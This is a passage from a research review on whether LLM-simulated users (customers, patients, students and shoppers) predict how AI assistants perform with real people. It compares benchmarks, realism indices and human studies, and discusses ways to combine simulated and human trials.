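Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative, forthcoming customers put the assistant in "easy mode". That is plausible, but they didn't vary each behaviour separately to see which ones raise the success rate. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, cast doubt on whether being forthcoming raises it much. They kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant for 375 tasks and found that changing the simulated user could move its average score by 15.2 points. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the assistant asked for it. This had little effect on the score, although in successful conversations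 it saved the assistant about one tool call.

Not all language models share the same faults. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares simulated replies with what real users wrote at the same point in a conversation. Real users' pushback depended on whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed their view. The main GPT model in the study showed this effect much less, but another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users.

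### An index of realism

To compare simulated users, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, information given, clarification and reactions to errors. Each averages several comparisons of the form

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulated users' figure and H is the people's. Identical figures score 100. For messages of three words or fewer, GPT-4o's 1.0% and people's 29.0% give a score of only 6.7.

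ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how far success rates with simulated users are from those with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the absolute gap between the two success rates at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. If the simulated success rate is ten points too high at levels containing half the tasks and ten points too low at the others, the ECE is 0.10, even though the overall success rate matches the human one. Eval measures how closely a model's answers to a questionnaire about the conversation match people's answers.

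The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. Comparing separate groups of people with each other gave 92.7.

| | Groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
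| Task success, 100 · (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Questionnaire answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a low index because it doesn't write like a customer. Yet it matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another, and more closely than either of the models with a higher index. The index is therefore a poor guide for someone who only wants to forecast success. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations and similarly found that simulated users who resemble people in style don't necessarily produce the same success rates or kinds of failure.

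Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
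| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ECE | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved closer to the human figures, but uncertainty moved past the human figure, and emotional messages became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. Simulated success rates also matched people's less closely. This was a small test of one set of instructions on one model, so it doesn't rule out that other instructions would work better.

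*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a later, more systematic attempt, in which a program writes personas for simulated users and repeatedly revises its own code to make their conversations more like human ones, including those that Zhou and colleagues collected. Annotators took these simulated users for human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary simulated users. In a live study with people, training assistants on them raised task success by 23% over default baselines. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that simulated users should be judged by how well the assistants trained with them serve people. But even if a simulated user is good for training, the scores assistants get with it may not accurately predict how they will perform with people.

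### When the program and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the people in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the assistant had completed their task. They said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program scored as successes. They rated efficiency, smoothness and their willingness to use the assistant again almost the same whether the program scored the conversation as a success or a failure.

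If the 63.6% success rate applies to all 495 conversations, the program counted about 315 successes and 180 failures. People would have counted about 338 successes, or 68%, which is close to the program's total even though they would have disagreed with its ratings of about 231 conversations, nearly half.

Both the program and the customers can misjudge the assistant. The program accepts only one final state of the database, so it can reject another acceptable solution, and other researchers have found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and scoring. It can also give full marks when the assistant correctly refuses a request, which a customer may not consider a success. But customers can't see the database, so someone whom the assistant charged for three bags instead of one may leave satisfied and notice the mistake only on their card statement.

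Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, studied this second problem. Three people read 150 conversations between assistants and simulated customers in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and rated how satisfying they were. According to the program, 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not help predict whether the program would count the task as complete. The raters had no task of their own, so they may have cared less about the outcome than a customer would.

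Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the program misses aspects of customers' experience, while Bodhwani and colleagues emphasise that satisfaction is an incomplete measure of the outcome. A company needs to know about both, because a polite assistant that books the wrong flight needs a different fix from an unpleasant one that books the right flight.

Having a language model rate the assistant in the customer's place doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant much higher than the people in Zhou and colleagues' study did for seeming human and for being worth using again, but slightly lower for completing the task.

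### Participants in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the assistant and ran all 115 shop tasks with four language models as the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers who used different simulated customers could easily mistake a difference of nearly nine points for an improvement in the assistant.

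The researchers then chose 18 shop tasks of varying difficulty and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person did four tasks. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so they wouldn't influence how people behaved. The table shows participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country.

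| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

(The calibration error is an ECE in percentage points, using six levels of difficulty.)

The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference was statistically significant, even after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

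The assistant's success rate with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks was 50.0%, which is almost exactly the rate for the first US group but more than ten points above the rate for the second. A company that relied on the simulated figure would not learn that its assistant was serving one group of customers much worse than another.

Telling the simulated user which country it was from did not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. The same approach raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points and barely changed it for Nigerians. Instructing the simulated user to be less polite improved the fit for speakers of African American Vernacular English, Indians and Kenyans, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians.

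### Too pessimistic on hard tasks, too optimistic overall

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated the assistant's success with US participants on the hardest tasks. The assistant never succeeded on these tasks with simulated users, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Simulation overestimated success on other tasks, where the assistant succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% of the time with people.

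Simulation inflated scores on average, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, even though it was too pessimistic about the hardest tasks. Across the 18 tasks, simulated success was 50.0%, against 45.2% for all US participants. The size of the error could also differ between the two studies because they used different assistants and tasks.

Part of the underestimate probably comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and put the tasks that the assistant failed all five times in the hardest group. With people, the success rate on those tasks could only stay at zero or go up. A task that the assistant would complete 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵), so some tasks may have been in the hardest group by chance.

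Five runs are too few to sort tasks reliably. When the researchers ran the simulation again with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. They attribute this to the new instructions, but a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about 75% of the time by chance.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for the large drop at the 60% level. The variety of real customers may also contribute. A simulated user that words a request much the same way every time may run into the same obstacle every time. Among dozens of people, some will word it in a way that avoids the obstacle, and others will run into problems the simulated user never does.

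### People playing a part

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who was at fault. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the assistant's own mistakes and might pay too little attention to helping confused customers.

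Some of that confusion may come from the experiment. Participants had to study an instruction about somebody else's order and remember its conditions. A real customer may be vague, but already knows what they bought and why they want to return it. The success rates with people may therefore underestimate those with real customers, in which case part of the measured gap comes from role-playing. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a language model accepted as careful role-play, while a real company also has to serve careless customers.

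Both studies simulated the shop or airline, whether the customer was a person or a program. They therefore measure only the gap between simulated and human customers. Nobody lost money or missed a flight, and the rules were simpler than a real company's, so the 63.6% result with human customers is not an estimate of how GPT-5.2 would do at a real airline.

### Whether the ranking of assistants carries over

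Each study also tested only one assistant with people, so neither can show whether simulated users would rank several assistants correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, but only with simulated users. The order of the simulated users on the index was fairly stable, but this doesn't show whether they would put the assistants in the right order.

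Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence so far in *Screen Before You Serve*. They compared four versions of a card-delivery assistant that the digital bank Nubank had used with customers in Brazil. For each version, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones with a commercial simulator, Snowglobe. A language model scored both sets on the same five checks, such as whether the assistant had failed to reissue a card.

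The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. The ranking was mostly right even though simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations but in only 22.4% of simulated ones.

The evidence is limited because there were only four versions. Four of the 24 possible orders agree with the real one at least this well, so a random guess would do so about 17% of the time. The researchers had also used another 4,000 real conversations with these versions to set up their simulators, and a new company would have no such conversations. Two of the authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

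Alcobaça and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator, in which one language model wrote the customer's messages and another made up the tools' results. This simulator ranked the best version last. As with the simulated pilots in the lunar landing game, the choice of simulated user could have determined which design came out best.

Nubank later used simulation to develop a successor to the card-delivery assistant, and then to choose a new language model for it. In live comparisons, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points with the successor and by another 8.8 with the new model. Customer satisfaction rose sharply with the first change and did not change significantly with the second. The versions that simulation favoured did well, but the paper reports no live test of versions that did badly in simulation, so we don't know whether some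 of those would have done better.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study outside customer service, 530 people from 52 countries each talked to the same four assistants about subjects such as their own values and emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's profile. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as people did. But it picked the same favourite as the person it was imitating only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Simulated users can therefore get the average ranking right while imitating individuals poorly. The study measured which assistant people preferred rather than task completion.

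Choosing between similar assistants is harder. Bodhwani and colleagues had simulated customers talk to 25 assistants and compared a language model's ratings of the conversations with τ²-bench's automatic scores. When two assistants' success rates were far apart, the worse one got the higher rating less than 1% of the time. When the rates were within ten points of each other, this happened 31% of the time. Among the better half of the assistants, 55% of pairs were that close. No people acted as customers, so these errors come from the rating alone, and any differences between simulated and real customers could add to them.

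## Health, tutoring and shopping assistants tested on simulated users and on people

Simulated users have more chances to behave differently from people in health, tutoring and shopping than in τ-bench, where the customer's instruction contains every fact the assistant needs. Someone who asks a chatbot about a severe headache has to work out which facts matter and then decide whether to trust the answer. A student has to follow the explanation, and a shopper may not know what they want until they see it.

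### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to judge medical scenarios and gave most participants a language model to help. They released a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

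The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

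For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. They also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient, ten for each combination of scenario and assistant. They told GPT-4o to use plain language, invent no symptoms and act as though it had no medical knowledge.

| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
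| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. With that ratio, if a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would.

The simulated results were therefore misleading about whether the assistants helped, as well as about how often people using them identified their condition. A developer who compared the simulated patients' 60.7% with that 47% would have concluded that the assistants helped, when people did better without them.

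Bean and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were hard for people. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the two sets of scores. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, so if simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people would score only about 6 to 10 points higher. The margins of error ran from 0.25 to 0.38, so two of the three slopes could be zero. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no relationship.

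The slopes for the course of action may understate how well simulation separated hard scenarios from easy ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the simulated patients were right either every time or never. Suppose people scored 20% wherever simulated patients scored 0%, and 70% wherever they scored 100%. Simulation would have separated the scenarios perfectly, but the slope would be only 0.5. This can't explain the slopes for conditions, which were close to zero.

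### Where the conversations failed

The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of their conversations with people, averaging about 69%. That is 26 percentage points lower than when the assistants received the full scenario. The rate at which people named a relevant condition in their final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

Some of the losses during the conversation came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, people left information the model needed out of their first message, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One person seems to have held back details to test the model's suggestions.

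The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

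A simulated patient is likely to do better at both stages. It can describe the whole scenario accurately. When told to act without medical knowledge, it still has what GPT-4o learned in training, which may help it recognise the best suggestion.

Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring, since a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one. The participants were also healthy people reading about symptoms. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave more out.

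### Profiles for simulated students and writers

One way to make simulated users more realistic is to give each one the habits of a particular person. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The study collected 909 conversations in which 107 people either worked through a maths problem with a tutor or drafted an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. Afterwards, people rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The students also submitted an answer, and the writers rated their finished document.

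GPT-4o then played the users, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the assistants. Without a profile, its messages to the tutor averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each person's conversation and write a profile with up to three parts:

- Knowledge and preferences. For a student, this meant how well they understood each concept in the problem. For a writer, it included details such as the tone they wanted.
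- Writing style, such as grammar mistakes, slang and mathematical notation.
- Interaction style, such as message length, how often the person asked for clarification and how they responded to corrections.

The interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, but the full profile was necessary for writing. The table shows how closely the order of the simulated ratings matched the order of the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

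| Rank correlation for interaction ratings | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Individual conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

(Each of the 27 groups covers one assistant at one level of difficulty or with one type of document.)

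Dou and colleagues emphasise the 27 groups, where profiles clearly helped. Someone choosing an assistant would care more about the ranking of the nine assistants. For tutoring, simulated users without profiles already produced an almost correct ranking, and adding profiles made it slightly worse.

For writing, people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. With 51 conversations per assistant, the order within that range is largely luck, which left little of a ranking to predict. Profiles were more useful for predicting ratings of the finished documents, where the correlation across the nine assistants rose from 0.57 to 0.90.

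When Dou and colleagues told the simulated writers only how long their messages should be, the correlation for the 27 groups also rose to 0.71, as high as with the full profile.

These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because each profile came from the same conversation whose rating it helped to predict. If a bad tutor frustrated a student, the profile might describe the student as easily frustrated, and the simulated conversation might then go badly too. A developer testing a new assistant has no conversations with it from which to build profiles. A fairer test would build profiles from people's conversations with one assistant and use them to predict ratings of another.

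Individual conversations are hard to predict partly because people differ. Among 34 pairs of people who worked on the same problem with the same tutor, only one person reached the right answer in 35% of pairs. Even a simulator that imitated one student perfectly would therefore often mispredict another student's result.

Ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring success. Students using Phi-3 Medium, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest success rate of the nine groups (79%) but gave their tutor the second-lowest rating. The Phi-3 models sometimes revealed the solution in their first message. Dou and colleagues removed those conversations, but Phi-3 Medium may have revealed too much in others.

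When simulated students with profiles later used Phi-3 Medium, only 51% reached the right answer, a lower rate than for people. With GPT-4 Turbo, the simulation overestimated success, at 84% for simulated students and 65% for people. Among seven assistants with both figures, the ranking by simulated success has almost no relation to the ranking by human success. This is a rough comparison, because people chose their own problems, the simulated students worked on a fixed set, and each figure comes from at most 50 conversations. Still, it suggests that a simulator that predicts ratings well may not predict how much students achieve.

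### Training on human conversations

Another approach is to train the simulated user on records of what real people did. Sha and colleagues used recordings of robot operators, and *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used what people typed to a chatbot while answering 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers commonly use to test language models. People chatted with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B before choosing an answer, and earned ten cents for each correct one.

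When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 percentage points. When people chatted with the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people tried each question themselves first. A company deciding whether the larger model was worth its price might decide differently depending on which figure it used.

People lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, the stronger model, by asking incomplete or slightly different questions. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the person chose a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. People using GPT-4o were more accurate than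 GPT-4o alone on 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%.

Chang and colleagues built the simulated user by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o on people's conversations about 237 of the questions. Each human message became a training example, with the question and the conversation so far as the input. A final example from each conversation trained the model to give the answer the person chose, even if it was wrong. The researchers then tested the simulated user on the other 159 questions by having it generate whole conversations from scratch.

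| Forecast of people's accuracy on each question | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

(The correlations use only questions with at least five human answers for that assistant.)

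Training the simulated user raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. The untrained simulated user rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated their accuracy. It predicted which questions people would find hard less well than the model's own answers did, so the test was better without it. Compared with the model's own answers, the trained simulated user improved the correlation by 0.14 for GPT-4o but only 0.04 for Llama.

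Some of the remaining error comes from the human data. When five people answer a question, one person's choice changes the measured accuracy by 20 points, and no simulator can predict that chance variation.

The test used new questions but the same two assistants that appeared in the training conversations. It doesn't show that the simulated user could predict results with a third assistant, which might lead people to ask different questions. The simulated robot operators built from recordings have the same limitation, because people steer differently once an assistant helps them.

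Kantharuban and Mueller combined profiles with training in a system called CUE, which is trained on a large collection of conversations to turn the record of a conversation into written instructions for a simulated user. They tested it on the writing tasks from SimulatorArena, with GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulated user. The quality scores of the simulated documents differed from those of the matching human documents by an average of 2.21 points out of 10, compared with 5.80 for an earlier profile method, RealUserSim. Scores for two people with the same task differed by about 0.85 to 1.48 points, so the simulation still added error beyond the normal variation between people.

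Profiles can also make forecasts worse. In Kantharuban and Mueller's customer service tests, using Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer without a profile produced a success rate 21 points away from the rate with real people. CUE cut the error to 12 points, but RealUserSim increased it to more than 30. With the older Llama 3.1 8B as the customer, even CUE increased the error, from 21 points to over 30. A company that adds profiles therefore needs to check success rates against those of real people again, even if the conversations look more natural.

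### Shoppers and their digital twins

Unlike the health and exam questions, the shopping tasks had no correct answers. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested *FlashBack*, had 40 people shop on Amazon with the help of Rufus, the site's AI assistant. Each person did two tasks within a set budget, choosing either a monitor and a wedding outfit or a chair and a hiking jacket.

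Before shopping, people answered a 15-minute survey about their background, personality and shopping habits. The researchers used the answers to create a "digital twin" of each person, a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that could click and type on the real website. Each twin did the same tasks as the person and filled in the same questionnaire afterwards.

| Average per session | People | Twins |
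|---|---|---|
| Turns in the conversation | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Total length of messages, in characters | 120 | 218 |

People and twins had conversations of similar length with Rufus and gave it similar ratings on most measures, including coherence, enjoyment, helpfulness, trust and how well it understood their requests. With 40 participants, though, the study could have missed moderate differences.

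The twins also matched people closely on whether to buy anything (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement). But everyone in the human study found something to buy, so a program that always bought the first product would have matched them perfectly. The two groups' opening messages were moderately similar in meaning, but the researchers had given both groups the same product and budget to ask for.

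People and their twins then acted quite differently. The similarity between their sequences of actions averaged 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a twin chose the same product as its person in 1.3% of sessions. Twins looked at more options than people but agreed with each other more often, and 45% of their choices were duplicates, compared with 23% among people. The simulated patients in the health study also gave more uniform results than people.

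Twins were less satisfied than people with the products they chose, yet their written comments on Rufus were almost entirely positive. People also praised its speed, but some complained that it showed them clothes for the wrong gender or too few options at once. A designer looking for problems to fix would have learned more from those complaints than from the average ratings. The paper contradicts itself about whether people or twins more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search, so a designer can't use that result.

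Sun and colleagues suggest using twins for early feedback and people for final judgements. Their study tested only Rufus, so it can't show whether twins would choose the better of two shopping assistants. It also doesn't show how much the personal profiles contributed. Comparing each person with someone else's twin would be an easy way to check. If the match were just as good, the twins would be imitating shoppers in general.

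### Rankings, success rates and hard questions

The studies seem to disagree about simulated users partly because they ask them to predict different things.

| | Assistants people used | Level | Ranking of assistants | Difficulty of individual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, health | 3 | Too high by at least 13 points for actions and 26 for conditions | Not compared | Weak link for actions, none for conditions |
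| Dou and colleagues, tutoring | 9 | Success too high for some assistants, too low for others | Good for ratings, apparently poor for success | Not reported by problem |
| Dou and colleagues, writing | 9 | Not compared | With profiles, good for documents, weak for interaction | Not reported by topic |
| Chang and colleagues, exam questions | 2 | Much too high before training | Too few assistants to judge | Moderate after training |
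| Sun and colleagues, shopping | 1 | Most ratings similar | Not possible | Not compared |

As with robots, a simulation error that is the same size for two assistants changes their scores but not their order. Suppose people succeed 60% of the time with one tutor and 45% with another, and simulated students, who never leave out a detail, score 20 percentage points higher with both. The better tutor still ranks first, but a school that used it expecting one in five students to fail would see two in five fail.

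In the exam study, GPT-4o's performance dropped more than Llama's when the models were tested with people instead of alone. A simulated user that did not reproduce this difference would exaggerate GPT-4o's lead but still rank it first.

Simulation is more likely to rank two assistants in the wrong order when they require the user to do different things. For example, one health assistant might list five possible conditions, while another asks two questions and then makes a single recommendation. Simulated patients may be good at picking the right condition from a list, while the people in the health study were not. Simulation would then favour the first assistant, even if people did better with the second. Small changes to one assistant are less likely to cause this problem than a completely different style of conversation.

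Predicting which questions people will find hard is a separate problem from predicting their average success rate. If people succeed on 90% of attempts at one question and 30% at another, a simulator that predicts 60% for both gets the average right but doesn't show which question is harder. This matters a great deal to a company deciding which symptoms its assistant can safely discuss, though it might not matter to one choosing between two assistants.

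### Newer models

People in the health, tutoring, writing and exam studies used only assistants from 2024 or earlier. Dou and colleagues also tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, but only on simulated users. GPT-5 came first overall, and 90% of its simulated students solved their problem. Without a matching human study, that figure is weak evidence of how many real students would.

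No one seems to have published a repeat of the health study with newer models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) tested six more recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases, without any conversations with patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) studied tools that judge how urgently a patient needs care, and used GPT-5.2 to run one of the tools, play the patient and act as a judge. With the same model in all three roles, the simulated patient may describe symptoms in the way the tool understands best, and the judge may overlook the tool's usual mistakes.

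*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still relies on the results from Bean and colleagues. It argues that most medical tests of LLMs begin with a case that someone has already organized, which doctors normally do themselves by questioning the patient. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases.

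Developers have also started using newer models to simulate users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5, which its researchers chose after five experts rated the realism of six candidates. As in customer service, realistic simulated users don't guarantee accurate success rates.

The best recent evidence comes from customer service, where GPT-5.2 still succeeded more often with most simulated customers than with people. The results could differ in health, where Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people will benefit.

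Better medical knowledge alone can't much improve how often models name a relevant condition, because the 2024 models already did so 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model would have to ask about the symptoms people leave out, and then give advice that makes the right choice obvious. Knowledge could help more with the course of action, which the 2024 models got right only 56% of the time. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios so that the models could not have seen them in training. Those scenarios are now public, so a repeat of the study would need new ones.

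## Combining simulated and human trials before an assistant is released

GPT-5.2's success rate on τ-bench was up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people. Zhou and colleagues still recommend using simulation to compare assistants broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. They want developers to report whether the ranking of the assistants and the main conclusions stay the same with people as in simulation. They don't say how large the smaller set should be, and they haven't tried the procedure.

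### From screening to a limited release

A company could combine simulated and human trials, then finish with a limited release. Suppose it has 12 versions of an assistant that handles returns.

1. Run all 12 on the same 2,000 tasks with at least two different simulated users, and drop the versions that do badly with all of them.
2. Have people do a random sample of those tasks with the three or four versions that remain.
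3. Check whether people's results put the versions in the same order. If they don't, trust the people, and find out why the simulation was wrong before using it again.
4. Give the best version to a small, randomly chosen share of customers while the rest keep the old assistant. Decide beforehand which results would stop the release.

Zhou and colleagues point out that when several simulated users agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model or one set of instructions. Simulated users still can't replace the human trial, since they may all share a fault.

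Screening in simulation can drop a good version, and the later steps won't reveal the mistake because that version is never tested with people. The laggy pilot in the lunar landing game could have led a team to abandon an idea that nearly doubled people's success rate. A company can check for such mistakes by adding to the human trial one version that did badly in simulation.

The human trial also has to be large enough to rank the versions. If people succeed about 64% of the time and each version gets 200 conversations, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. A trial of that size can confirm a lead of 15 points but not one of 5. Detecting a 5-point lead reliably would take about 1,450 conversations per version. When two versions are that close, the company may do better to choose the cheaper one.

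*CRAFT* (2026) describes an assistant for analysing business data and the rules set before its planned rollout. Wrong answers and failed operations block the release. Milder problems, such as losing track of earlier parts of a conversation, lead to further review and retraining.

### Separate data for tuning and for judging

A company that has collected human conversations will want to use them to make its simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving the simulated users with one set of conversations and testing them against another, with different people and tasks. They kept their own 451 participants' conversations out of training for the same reason.

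Suppose a simulated user succeeds 12 percentage points more often than people do on the same 200 tasks, and an engineer rewrites its instructions until the two rates match. Some of the changes make the simulated user more like people in general, but others may fit only those 200 tasks, for example by making it forget an order number where a participant did. Its success rate on new tasks might still be 8 points too high. Retesting on the original 200 wouldn't show this, because the engineer rewrote the instructions to make the rates match on those tasks.

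Choosing among simulated users causes a milder form of the same problem. If a company tries 31 of them and keeps the one that best matches 200 human conversations, the match is probably partly luck and will probably be worse on the next 200. Developers who fix the failures they saw in a human trial also need new human trials to measure the improved assistant.

Splitting the human conversations leaves fewer for training the simulated user and fewer for judging it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use every conversation for both. A developer could divide the conversations into five parts, train five copies of the simulated user on four parts each, and judge each copy on the part left out. In the paper's tests, this consistently gave more precise results than setting aside a fixed share for training. The method suits automatic training better than instructions that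 an engineer rewrites by hand, because the engineer can't forget conversations they have already read.

### Correcting a simulated score with human trials

A developer can also use a small human trial to correct the score from a large simulated one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming that the predictions are accurate, and more accurate predictions give narrower intervals. Here the trusted measurements are the outcomes of the human trial, and the predictions are the outcomes of the simulated one.

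Let Y be the outcome of a task with a person and f the outcome with a simulated user, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure. The developer has N simulated runs, plus n other tasks that both a person and a simulated user have done. Then

estimate = (mean of f over the N runs) + (mean of Y − f over the n paired tasks)

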